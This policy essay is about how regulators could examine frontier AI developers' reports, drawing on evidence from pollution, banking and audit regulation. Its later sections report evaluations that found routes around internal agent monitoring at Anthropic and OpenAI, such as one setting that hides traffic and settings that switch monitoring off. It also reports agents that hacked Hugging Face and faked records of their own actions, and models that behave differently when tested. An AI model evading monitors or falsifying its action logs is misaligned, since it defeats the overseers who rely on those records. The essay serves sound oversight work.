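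*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence against relying on random visits. Duflo and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the inspection rate at one group of factories, and assigned the extra inspections at random. Compliance improved only slightly, because the random inspections found fewer of the extreme polluters than the inspections the regulator chose. When it chose for itself, the regulator visited half the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using a model based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the regulator's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

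Targeting worked even though the regulator had poor information about pollution, and Duflo and colleagues found that better monitoring would have reduced emissions further. This is encouraging for common reports, which would give an AI regulator better information for targeting. But the Indian regulator already had some idea which factories were dirty. A new AI regulator will have no examination history and will get much of its information from the companies it examines, so it should expect less from targeting at first.

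The PCAOB, which oversees American auditors, also uses both methods. According to its *Basics of Inspections*, most of the audits it reviews are ones it thinks have a heightened risk of serious misstatement, and it picks some at random. Inspectors review only parts of each audit. Under the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, the audit firm cannot limit or influence the choice. AI examiners should insist on the same condition, or companies will steer them towards the runs with the fewest problems.

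Without random selection, it is hard to generalise from a year's inspection results. In 2015 the PCAOB's chairman, James Doty, asked whether some randomisation would help the board judge how widespread audit deficiencies were (Whitehouse, 2015). The Center for Audit Quality, which speaks for the audit profession, still cautions that inspection results may not represent a firm's audits overall.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) reports that deficiency rates at the four largest audit firms fell to 8% in the 2025 inspections. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% to 28% and then to 5% in two years, and the odds of that happening by chance were about 1 in 6,000. The firms may have improved a great deal, or the inspectors may have picked easier audits or become more lenient. If the PCAOB had drawn a fixed share of its sample the same way every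 year, it could at least have ruled out easier picks. An AI regulator should publish the results of its random picks separately so that it can rule out that explanation when its own results change.

### Examining every company

The PCAOB inspects all of the largest audit firms. NACD's *A Candid Conversation with a PCAOB Board Member* describes a year-round review that covers each firm's system of quality control, including training and independence, and a selection of its audits. Inspectors have typically looked at 50 to 60 audit files at each of the four largest firms, and around 30 at firms in the next tier. The PCAOB may soon put more weight on quality control. Starling Insights' *Modernizing US PCAOB Audit Inspections* (2026) reports that PCAOB staff have outlined an approach that would move away from individual audits and use a firm's quality control to guide inspections.

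Frontier AI also has only a handful of companies, each with a huge number of records. The regulator in the invented case would probably do better to visit all five developers every year than to examine three of the twelve runs. At each company, examiners would first test the controls that apply to every run, such as how staff count compute, who can reach the weights and what happens when a monitoring program raises an alarm. A mistake in the counting method would affect all of a company's reports, so examiners could find it by checking any one of them.

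Examiners would then choose runs and draw records from them. Picking one run by lot at each company would cover five of the twelve runs and raise the average chance of including a single false report from 25% to 42%. The smallest developer filed only one report, so examiners would be certain to examine it. The company with four runs could hide a false report more easily, so they should also examine its largest run every year. Five visits would take more examiner time than three unless each was shorter, but a few hundred random checks can replace a good deal of reading.

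Regulators could still use risk scores to decide how long a visit should last and which extra runs to examine, but a low score would no longer exempt a company from being visited.

Visiting every company also helps examiners find undeclared runs. While there, they can draw from the full list of jobs on the company's chips and ask which report covers each large job. They would probably miss a small secret run among thousands of jobs, but they could check the biggest jobs one by one.

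If many more companies reach the threshold, the regulator will have to choose between companies again. It could keep annual visits for the leading developers, choose randomly among the others, and follow up suspicious reports. Sampling would work better with the larger group than with twelve reports. For example, if three of thirty smaller developers had filed false reports, a random draw of ten would include at least one of them 72% of the time.

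## How developers might change what they report

A developer whose report helps decide whether examiners visit has a reason to make that report look unremarkable. In the invented case, the smallest developer halved its compute figure, which lowered its risk score. This is one kind of strategic reporting. A company reports strategically when it tries to reduce scrutiny by changing what it reports, or by changing what it does so that it has less to report. A developer can also report only favourable test results, arrange its work so that a legal definition no longer covers it, or time its actions to fall between the relevant dates.

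Lying to a regulator is usually illegal, but the other behaviours may break no rule, so bigger fines won't stop them. Lawmakers have to change the rules instead, and every change has drawbacks. There is little direct evidence on AI developers, who have only just begun to file such reports, but banks, taxpayers, cities and factories have been reporting for much longer.

### False figures

Large banks are a fairly close parallel because they report figures about their own risk that outsiders cannot easily check. Under the international Basel rules, a bank uses its own model to estimate its "value at risk", usually the trading loss it should exceed on only one day in a hundred. The higher the estimate, the more capital the bank must hold, so a bank short of capital has a reason to underreport its risk. Regulators later check the estimate by counting the days when losses exceeded it.

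Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected these counts for 16 large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. Accurate estimates would have produced about 0.63 bad days per bank each quarter. The average over the whole period was 0.54, but it was 0.09 before the financial crisis and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. When a bank started a quarter with capital one standard deviation lower (a moderately large difference), it had 1.17 more bad days that quarter, which is over twice the whole-period average.

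Poor models might explain some of this, so Begley and colleagues also looked at a threshold in the rules. A bank with five bad days in a year faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. One more bad day therefore matters more to a bank just below the threshold than to one just above it, which already faces much of the penalty. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many bad days in the next quarter as banks just below it, and the quality of their models is unlikely to have changed sharply at exactly that point. The link between low capital and under-reporting was also stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most needed good figures.

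An AI regulator should therefore look harder at a developer that is running out of money or falling behind its rivals, and should expect odd behaviour near any threshold. But it could not easily repeat the banking analysis. A bank's estimate can be checked against market results every trading day, while there is no similar check on a claim that a model is unlikely to help someone build a weapon. There are also too few developers. Five companies filing quarterly would take about 25 years to produce the 497 observations that the banking study had.

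Tax research suggests that people misreport much less when someone else reports the same figure. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Henrik Kleven and colleagues describe an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, a random half of whom were thoroughly audited. Evasion was close to zero for income that employers, banks and other third parties also reported, and roughly 40% for income that only the taxpayer reported. The next year, the tax authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen taxpayers. The letters increased self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties, where there was little evasion to deter.

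Regulators could check the compute a developer reports against its cloud provider's invoices, much as tax authorities check wages against employers' returns. A developer that owns its data centres is more like a self-employed worker, who has no employer to report their income. Both kinds of developer would self-report test results and internal use. Cloud records also deserve a little less trust than a Danish payslip, because some providers depend on one developer more heavily than most employers depend on any single employee.

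To counter milder distortions, *Training Compute Thresholds* proposes that the regulator compare the threshold with the geometric mean of the hardware and model estimates (the square root of their product). Across 23 models, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A developer with estimates of 0.9 × 10^25 and 1.26 × 10^25 could no longer pick the lower one to stay below the EU's threshold, because the geometric mean is about 1.06 × 10^25. However, developers would have to do more paperwork and disclose trade secrets.

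### Selective test results

A model that passes a safety test only half the time has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A developer that reported only one pass would mislead the regulator about the model, even if the report of that attempt was true. In tests for dangerous abilities, where a lower score suggests a safer model, a developer could report a low score obtained by testing an early version or giving the model few tools.

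The regulator could make developers say in advance how many attempts they will make and then list every one, including any they abandon. But if every unflattering result had to go into the report, developers might run fewer tests, as a cautious lawyer would advise. It would be better to apply the rule only to a short list of required tests and leave developers free to run others outside it.

Missing results deserve suspicion too. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) describes a method for detecting whether American local governments skip pollution monitoring when they expect the air to get worse. According to Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026), the inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported in 2025 that soot rose by about 4% when some daily monitors went down, and by 9% at sites that take readings every third day. The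 conditions that make the air worse could also damage equipment, so this does not prove that anyone switched off a monitor on purpose.

The EPA dealt with this problem at power plants by making missing data expensive. Under its Acid Rain Program, if a plant had too many gaps in its emissions data, the agency filled them with the highest recent reading. The economist Eric Zou told Resources, an environmental policy outlet, that compliance with the programme's data requirements was very high. An AI regulator could likewise treat a missing test result as if the model had shown the dangerous ability, and this rule would work as well for five companies as for hundreds of power plants. To avoid being harsh on honest developers, the regulator should give them a few days to rerun a test that crashed.

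Developers can also report distorted results without intending to, because some models recognise tests and behave differently in them.

### Work that falls outside a definition

Compute rules are especially easy to get around because the reported total depends so much on which computation is counted. Proposals differ most on distillation, in which a larger "teacher" model helps train a smaller "student". If the teacher no longer changes, *Training Compute Thresholds* would count only the computation it performs while helping the student. Casper and colleagues would also count the teacher's own training.

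The two counts can differ greatly. For example, a teacher model might take 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and its student might take 6 × 10^24, plus another 10^24 to run the teacher. The narrow count would be 7 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold, and the broad count would be about 3.1 × 10^26, which is 31 times the threshold.

Under the broad count, a company that distilled ten small models from one teacher would have to treat all ten as frontier models, even if some were weak. It might also need figures for a teacher that belongs to another company, although Casper and colleagues would accept a reasonable estimate. Common reports offer a simpler solution, because the teacher's training run is large enough to need its own report, even if the company never releases the teacher. If the developer also had to name the teacher of any model it distilled, the regulator could decide which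 students to examine more closely.

A developer could also divide its work among cloud providers so that none of them sees an unusually large run. If it split a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations equally between four providers, each would record only 3 × 10^25. The regulator could require providers to report customers above a much lower limit, along with their ultimate owners, and then add up the totals. But this would expose many customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI, and *Training Compute Thresholds* predicts that providers will resist such reporting if it threatens their clients' confidentiality. The study also finds it unclear whether the AI Act gives the EU authority to demand such data. With only a handful of developers, it would probably be enough to require each one to list all its providers and authorise them to answer the regulator's questions.

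Post-training creates a different gap, because developers can sometimes make a model much more capable with little extra compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* cites a small model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of the original compute. A rule that counts all training would record only about a 2% increase in compute. A lower threshold would cover many weak models and could still miss the improvement.

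A better rule would require a new report when the developer's own tests show a large gain. Another option, included in California's vetoed SB 1047, is a second, lower threshold for further training of a model that has already passed the first. Either rule would mean more reports, and the rule based on tests would also lead to arguments about how large a gain has to be. Developers have good technical reasons for the shift to post-training, so the shift alone is not evidence of evasion.

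Casper and colleagues and *Training Compute Thresholds* discuss several smaller gaps:

| Gap | How a developer could use it | Possible rule | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, openly available models do not count | Release a half-trained model, then finish training it | Count anything the same developer released in the previous six months | Penalises some honest open releases, and a patient developer can wait seven months |
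| Each company counts separately | Let one company start a model and another finish it | Treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer | Companies must share their figures, and informal deals may escape |
| A combined model counts only its largest part | Combine many models that are each just below the threshold | Add up the compute of all the parts | Overstates how capable the combined model is, and discourages a useful technique |
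| Safety work does not count | Describe ordinary training as safety work | Require a written justification that auditors can check | Officials must judge many borderline cases |

The two papers disagree about whether safety work should count towards a threshold. Casper and colleagues would exempt activities that only reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that a developer near a threshold has no reason to skip them. *Training Compute Thresholds* advises against judging techniques by their purpose, because training that makes a model safer can also make it more capable. A sensible compromise would exempt safety tests, which do not change the model, and count all safety training.

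### Timing

For decades, the EPA has let many air-monitoring sites take readings on only one day in six, because daily readings cost about twice as much. It publishes the monitoring calendar a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used 13 years of satellite data to compare the air near these sites on monitored and unmonitored days.

Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored days. The gap was more than 7% in counties that had recently come close to the legal limit. There was no gap at sites with daily readings, and at the other sites it disappeared once a monitor closed for good. Cities were also 10% more likely to issue public warnings about air quality on monitored days. These warnings ask residents to pollute less, so local governments, which suffer if a county breaks the limit, may have helped arrange the cleaner days.

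The average effect was small, but a county's air depends on many people and businesses. A developer can change what its AI agents do with a single instruction, so the same incentive might have a much larger effect. If the regulator asked what share of the agents' code the staff checked on the last day of the quarter, the developer could have everyone check code that day. The regulator should ask for an average over the whole quarter instead. The developer would then have to keep continuous records, but these cost much less for software than for air.

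Companies might also time their announcements to change a compute threshold. A regulator could keep the threshold up to date by automatically setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run. If that run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. A company could raise it to 2 × 10^26 by revealing a run of 2 × 10^27 just before the next review, even without releasing the new model. Its older models trained with 10^26 operations would then no longer have to meet the rules. If the company instead kept the run secret, the threshold would stay at 5 × 10^25 and smaller rivals would still have to comply.

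*Training Compute Thresholds* suggests relying on the trend across frontier models instead of the single largest run, and leans towards having a permanent expert body continuously reassess the threshold. This would make the threshold harder for developers to predict when they plan a run. The paper concedes that companies could time their disclosures to influence the experts too. Reports filed before training would make this tactic less effective, because the regulator would already know about the largest runs.

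### Who pays the auditor

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a way to stop private auditors from favouring the companies that pay them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. The market price of an audit was often less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors probably did not take them.

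The experiment covered 473 plants, and a randomly chosen half tried the new system. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the pollution standard. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to make such a false report. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they were more truthful at plants that did not choose or pay them. Plants in the new system then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues introduced all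 the changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most.

Gujarat's experience is a problem for AI laws that rely on licensed auditors. The state already certified its auditors every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could strike them off for inaccurate reports. False reporting was still widespread while the plants chose and paid the auditors. AI developers could instead pay into a fund and let the regulator choose the auditor.

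A system of randomly assigned auditors and repeat checks would be harder to run for AI than for industrial pollution. Random assignment is less useful when only a few auditors are qualified, and a second auditor cannot measure whether a safety plan is adequate the way an engineer measures smoke. The regulator could still have someone repeat a sample of the tests and recalculate the compute used. False reports may also be less common in the first place, because a famous AI company has more reputation to lose than a small chemical plant.

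### When a false report pays

A company that cared only about money would be deterred from filing a false report if:

chance of examination × chance of detection × penalty > gain

The chance of detection here means the chance that examiners notice a falsehood once they are examining the report that contains it. If a false figure is worth $50 million to a developer because it avoids a product delay, a single fine of $1 million, the most that California can impose for one violation, would not deter the developer even if it were certain to pay. A fine of 3% of turnover, the EU's usual limit, would be $1.2 billion for a developer with a turnover of $40 billion. That fine would deter the developer once the chance of examination multiplied by the chance of detection passed 50/1,200, or about 4%.

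In the invented case, the combined probability for a run that would be examined only if chosen at random was 8%. With a fine of $1.2 billion, the expected penalty would be $96 million, almost twice the gain. One random examination a year could therefore be enough of a deterrent if the fine were that large.

The threat of a fine would often not be enough to deter a developer from lying. If lying gained it $50 million, a company that expected a tenth of the maximum fine would be deterred only if the combined probability of being caught were at least about 42%. A developer with a turnover of $1 billion would risk a fine of at most $30 million, which is less than the gain even if it were certain to be caught. The gain could also be far more than $50 million if the lie helped a company release a leading model before its rivals.

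Making the company give up its gain as well would help, but the fine would still have to be large. With a $1 million fine, the company would stand to lose $51 million, and the combined probability would have to exceed 98% to deter it. A small company may fear the power to withdraw its model from the market more than either penalty.

The calculation also treats a dollar today as equal to a dollar next year. Begley and colleagues point out that a bank short of capital may accept the risk of a bigger charge later because it needs relief now. A developer that will run out of money unless it releases its model on time might make the same choice.

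### Why examinations should be unpredictable

Game theorists study this problem as an "inspection game", in which an inspector with limited resources and someone who may want to break the rules each try to anticipate the other. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) covers cases in which the inspected party can falsify the data the inspector relies on.

Regulators should be unpredictable about which runs they examine. In a simple example, a developer carries out one large run and one small run a year, and the regulator can examine only one of them. A false report would be worth $90 million for the large run and $30 million for the small one. The fine is $200 million, and an examination always detects a false report. If the regulator examines the large run every year, the developer can safely lie about the small one, and any other fixed schedule also leaves one run each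 year that the developer can safely lie about. If the regulator chooses by coin toss, a lie about either run carries an expected fine of $100 million, which is more than the lie is worth, so one examination a year can deter both lies.

The regulator could examine the large run more often than the small one instead of using equal odds. The large run needs more than a 45% chance of examination and the small one more than 15%, so a 70–30 split would also work.

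The regulator should publish these odds but keep the draw secret. Without a public commitment, it would be tempted to save money by skipping examinations whenever developers seemed honest, and developers would then be tempted to lie. According to Avenhaus and colleagues, an inspector can gain by acting as a "leader", announcing a strategy and sticking to it. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, found that when the inspector commits to a random schedule for a series of inspections, the inspected party obeys the rules as long as inspections remain.

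If developers saw the regulator use up its three examinations for the year by June, they could lie about their autumn runs with less risk of being caught. The regulator could avoid this by drawing some of the year's runs for examination after the year ends, since training records can last for years if the law requires developers to keep them.

If examiners visit every developer each year, companies will probably expect the visit, but examiners can still make it hard to predict which runs and records they will ask for.

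### Whistleblowers, signatures and corrections

Someone usually has to know that a figure is false, and the risk of exposure grows with the number of people who do. If 20 employees know and each has a 2% chance of telling the regulator, there is a 33% chance that at least one will, several times the 8% from the lottery. This estimate assumes that employees decide independently, but colleagues influence one another. Whistleblowers are less useful against legal avoidance because there may be no violation to report.

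*Training Compute Thresholds* recommends protected whistleblowing channels for employees of both AI developers and cloud providers. The protection should cover anyone who might see a false figure, including the engineers who run the chips and the accountants who pay for them. California's AI law leaves out many of these people. A whistleblower may give up a salary of around $1 million a year, so a right to sue over dismissal may not be enough. The regulator could pay whistleblowers a share of any fine, but this could attract weak or malicious complaints that take time to investigate.

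A signed statement from a senior executive would make it harder for the company to blame a false report on a junior employee. The statement should be specific. An executive can easily sign that a report is "fair and accurate", but would have to ask questions before signing that it lists every training run above the threshold and every attempt at the required tests. Lawyers would want similar assurances from each department, so the process would be slow, but it would leave a record that examiners could later use to see who had checked what.

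Companies also make honest mistakes, and the regulator should want to hear about them. Begley and colleagues cite economic research showing that offenders may prefer to confess and accept a guaranteed penalty if they would face a worse one when caught. For example, a developer might find an old error that is worth $50 million to it. Reporting the error would cost it $55 million, because it would have to give up the $50 million and pay a $5 million charge. If hiding the error carries an 8% chance of a $1.2 billion fine, the expected cost is $96 million, so the developer should confess. If the chance fell to 4%, the expected cost would be $48 million, and hiding the error would be cheaper. Leniency therefore works only if developers face a real prospect of examination.

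The regulator could waive fines for mistakes that a developer reports soon after finding them and before it learns of an examination. If the regulator waived fines for corrections made at any time, a developer could file a low figure, benefit from it and correct it a year later. The regulator should also leave corrections that qualify for the waiver out of the developer's risk score, or honest developers will get more visits than those that keep quiet.

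## The staff, access and computing power examiners need

In the invented case, the 8% chance of catching a false report depends on examiners spotting the falsehood in four out of five false reports they examine. Examiners who lacked experience or never saw the logs would catch fewer. The evidence on what examiners need comes partly from banking and partly from the work of outside researchers who were first invited inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026.

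### How many people

Suppose the regulator in the invented case sends eight people for ten weeks to each of its three examinations. A team might have two engineers who know large computing clusters, two people who test models, a security specialist, a data analyst, a lawyer and an experienced inspector to lead it. The three examinations take 240 person-weeks. A full-time employee works about 44 weeks a year after holidays and training, so the regulator needs the equivalent of five or six full-time examiners.

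If each of the year's 32 report sections takes three days to read, the reading adds 96 working days, or a little under half of one full-time job. If the regulator instead visited all five developers every year with teams of the same size, it would need 400 person-weeks, or about nine examiners.

Permanent teams at five AI developers would need 75 to 100 people, roughly ten times as many as annual visits, if each team were the size of the Federal Reserve's teams at large banks. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people at each of the eight largest bank groups, or 120 to 160 people in total.

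Judging by staff numbers, some public bodies could already supply nine examiners. In 2025 the European Commission said its AI Office had more than 125 staff, although their work also includes research funding and industrial policy. Britain's AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year at about the same time, but it cannot compel companies to give it access. In the United States, Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the body that became CAISI. These figures are too old to show what each body could do now. The American state offices are probably the least prepared, since California sends its reports to emergency planners and New York's oversight office has yet to receive its first filing.

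### What happens when examiners are scarce

In 1983 the federal agency that oversaw American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, moved a regional office from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Most of its supervisory staff did not move, and the number of examinations in the region fell. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche treated this as a natural experiment, because the federal rules stayed the same and thrifts in other regions kept their examiners. Thrifts in the affected region took more risk than similar ones elsewhere, and costly failures became more common.

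Government deposit insurance gave thrifts an unusual incentive to gamble, so an AI developer might react less strongly to a shortage of examiners. But a developer racing its rivals is also tempted to take risks, and the study suggests that rules have less effect when few people enforce them.

Examiners also have to be consistent with one another. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal and three co-authors studied American banks that state and federal examiners visit in turn on a fixed schedule. Both groups score banks on the same scale, yet federal examiners lowered a bank's score about twice as often. Because the same banks faced both groups, differences between banks cannot explain the gap. Agarwal and his co-authors traced it to the weight that state examiners gave to the local economy and, to some extent, to differences in the agencies' resources. They found no support for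 the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking.

AI examiners would probably disagree more than bank examiners do, because bank regulators have had decades to agree on what a sound bank looks like. An AI regulator could measure this disagreement in its first year by having two people who were not on a visit separately score the same file of evidence from it. If their scores differed widely, the regulator would know not to compare different developers' results.

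### Pay, fees and rotation

Pay rules are a bigger obstacle than money. If nine examiners each cost $1 million a year, about what Thomas says a good AI engineer earns, the total would be $9 million a year. A levy to cover this would cost each of the five developers $1.8 million, which they could easily afford. For permanent teams, the levy would be $15 million to $20 million per developer. American banks already pay for their own supervision through fees to the OCC.

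A levy does not help if the law forbids the regulator from paying high salaries. Congress has allowed federal bank regulators to set their own pay scales, above ordinary civil service rates, and could do the same for an AI regulator. Even those scales fall well short of $1 million, so a regulator would have to rely partly on people who wanted the work for reasons other than pay, or on specialists who joined for a single examination.

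Using short-term specialists makes it more important to restrict where examiners work afterwards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collects precedents from other fields. Certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined. Senior auditors face a similar one-year wait before taking senior financial jobs at a client. For AI examiners, the restriction should also cover jobs at the developer's competitors, because knowledge of its training methods would be valuable to them.

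Every such rule shrinks an already small pool of recruits. Charnock and colleagues think that excluding everyone with past ties to a frontier developer would be impractical, and put more weight on disclosing and managing conflicts of interest. Rotating examiners also takes time, because each new one must learn the company's systems from the beginning. Where there are too few people to rotate, colleagues who do not work at the company can review the examiners' findings instead.

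### What examiners need to see

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access for evaluators: using the company's own systems, questioning its staff, and reading its internal documents. They recommend combining all three, because each can expose gaps in the others. For example, a document may describe a monitoring program as covering every agent, but an engineer may know of an exception, and a live test can show how large it is. As a benchmark, they suggest giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, such as the company's own risk assessors. The company would have to give a specific reason for refusing any request beyond that.

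For an examination based on a common report, the necessary access depends on which entry the examiners want to check:

| Entry in the report | What examiners would need | Tried by outsiders in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Job records, chip logs, checkpoints and the engineers who counted | No published example |
| Test results | The model itself, the original transcripts and enough computing power to repeat the tests | Partly |
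| Monitoring of internal agents | The live monitoring system, its code and permission to attack it | Yes |
| Decisions about safety | Internal messages, minutes and interviews with staff of the examiners' choosing | Hardly at all |

Access to the model itself also comes in degrees. An outsider may see only the model's answers, or also the probabilities it gave to each word, or the results of the internal calculations in its hidden layers. Developers resist giving deeper access because it could expose trade secrets. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures what an auditor gains at each level and tests whether more questions or more computing power could make up for less access.

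Researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job on three tasks. For each task, they varied how much of the model the probe could access, how many queries it received and its size, which stood in for the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination 64 times.

In the first task, Goyal and colleagues used 1,650 small models trained for the purpose to test how well an auditor could estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. More queries and larger probes reduced the error considerably, while deeper access made little difference. The difference in treatment is a difference between the model's average answers for each group, so an auditor who sees enough answers can estimate it without deeper access.

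The second task is closer to strategic reporting. A dishonest developer receives a test question, runs the model on a different input and passes off that response as the answer. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by how often they rated a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes that saw only the final answers scored about 0.5, however many queries they had. Adding the model's raw score for its answer raised the probes' average score by 0.08, adding the last hidden layer by another 0.06 and adding the first by 0.05. With all three, the average was still only about 0.7, so even deep access would have left many fakes undetected.

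The third task was to spot lies by four openly available language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The hidden layer closest to the output added 0.13 to the score on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with that one layer scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000, while a probe with no hidden layers scored 0.90 even with 3,000.

These detectors were much worse at detecting kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie it was close to what guessing would give. More training data sometimes lowered scores on these unfamiliar lies, probably because the probes fitted details of the lies they were trained on. An examiner should therefore not assume a model is honest because a detector flags no lies.

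Goyal and colleagues conclude that laws should specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit. In lie detection, one extra layer gave nearly all the benefit, but manipulation detection also gained from the layer furthest from the output. A law that fixed one level of access for every audit would therefore give examiners too little for some tasks and expose more secrets than necessary for others. The first two tasks used tiny models and the third used test transcripts, so the numbers are a poor guide to what examiners would need for a frontier model. The study also covered only access to models. Examiners need the company's records to learn how many operations went into a training run.

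### How much computing power

Examiners need computing power for two jobs, one of which is repeating parts of a training run. At $2 a chip-hour, repeating a thousandth of the Llama 3.1 405B run would cost about $62,000. If examiners divided the run into 10,000 segments, repeating 29 of them would cost about $180,000, and repeating 300 would cost about $1.9 million. Sampling the same share of a run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly two and a half times as much.

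A regulator could afford this for a few runs a year. It would have more trouble finding suitable chips, because the examiners would want machines the developer did not control, and the developer would not want its weights to leave the building. A locked-off part of a third party's data centre might satisfy both, but nobody has set one up for this purpose.

The examiners' other job is to read records. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had used. A person who spent ten seconds on each entry would need more than 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. The investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which cost roughly $400,000, according to Charnock and colleagues. By comparison, eight examiners for ten weeks would cost about $1.8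 million at $1 million a year each. A regulator will therefore need to budget for AI analysis as well as salaries.

The agents were also often unreliable. Examiners can check such a tool by reading a random sample of the entries it dismissed. If they found nothing harmful in a sample of 300, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the dismissed entries were harmful. But in a collection of 1.2 million entries, that could still mean nearly 12,000 harmful ones.

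Examiners must also decide whose AI to use. A developer's own model may share the faults of the agents under examination, and Charnock and colleagues warn that models used to score other models might help them hide bad behaviour. Using a rival's model would mean sending one company's secrets to another. An openly available model running on the regulator's own machines avoids both problems, though it may be less capable.

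### Keeping the company's secrets

Reuters reported in October that developers' main worry about outside evaluators is that they could take secrets to a rival. Other fields have ways to manage this risk. According to Charnock and colleagues, banks must give European Central Bank inspectors a lockable room and read-only access to relevant systems. In American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer and cannot take copies away. Countries can object to individual nuclear inspectors, partly to protect industrial secrets.

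On-site work can be safer for the company than remote access, because nobody has to send login details or model weights over the internet, but it also makes it easier for the company to watch the examiners. If examiners work on company laptops and the company logs every search, it can tell which runs they suspect and prepare its answers. Charnock and colleagues recommend company devices and activity logs but warn that too much control over evaluators' notes would damage the evaluators' independence. Public examiners could keep their notes and list of selected records on the regulator's computers, and use company machines only to open the records.

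Security checks also take time, which makes surprise visits hard to arrange. A regulator could have a pool of examiners cleared at every developer in advance, so that any of them could visit at a day's notice.

### The first outsiders inside

The closest thing so far to a common report with follow-up is a private exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all answered the same detailed questionnaire about their models' abilities, internal use and monitoring, and each let METR test its most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which confidential facts could appear in the public one. METR found that the companies differed in how thoroughly they tracked internal use of computing power. Some might therefore struggle to complete the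 internal-use field of a common report, so a regulator should ask them to start keeping records before it asks for the figures.

In March, a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The system covered only traffic recognised as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An agent could avoid monitoring by changing a single setting to make its traffic look like something else. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. The system also missed the work of agents that other agents had started. Simple tricks reliably fooled the monitoring models, even when the models were given a warning about the attack.

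METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. The researchers also found two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. OpenAI said it had patched everything affecting its live safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the repairs.

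They also estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the agent traffic from OpenAI's more powerful internal models was eligible for monitoring, whereas OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored. The figures may cover different kinds of traffic or different dates, so the gap does not prove that OpenAI's figure was false. But an examination should find gaps like this, and a regulator with only the company's figure would have had little reason to doubt it.

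Investigators examined the Hugging Face attack on separate visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names three investigators, who worked at OpenAI for six days in total. They had planned for two days, but the first drafts raised further questions and OpenAI agreed to more visits. They found that agents had faked the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed.

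OpenAI set narrow terms for the investigation. Goyal and colleagues note that the investigators had seven agreed questions and could not question the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, while other accounts describe 18 days of activity. The investigators said in their report that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had less freedom in the monitoring exercise, where OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public received a broad summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had taken out.

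The visit to Anthropic took three person-weeks, the monitoring exercise at OpenAI about six, and the Hugging Face investigation less than four on site. The invented examination would take 80 person-weeks. If one person can find several serious flaws in three weeks, eight people in ten weeks should be able to examine much more than a monitoring system. However, the early visitors may have found the easiest flaws, since nobody from outside had looked before.

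### From pledges to programmes

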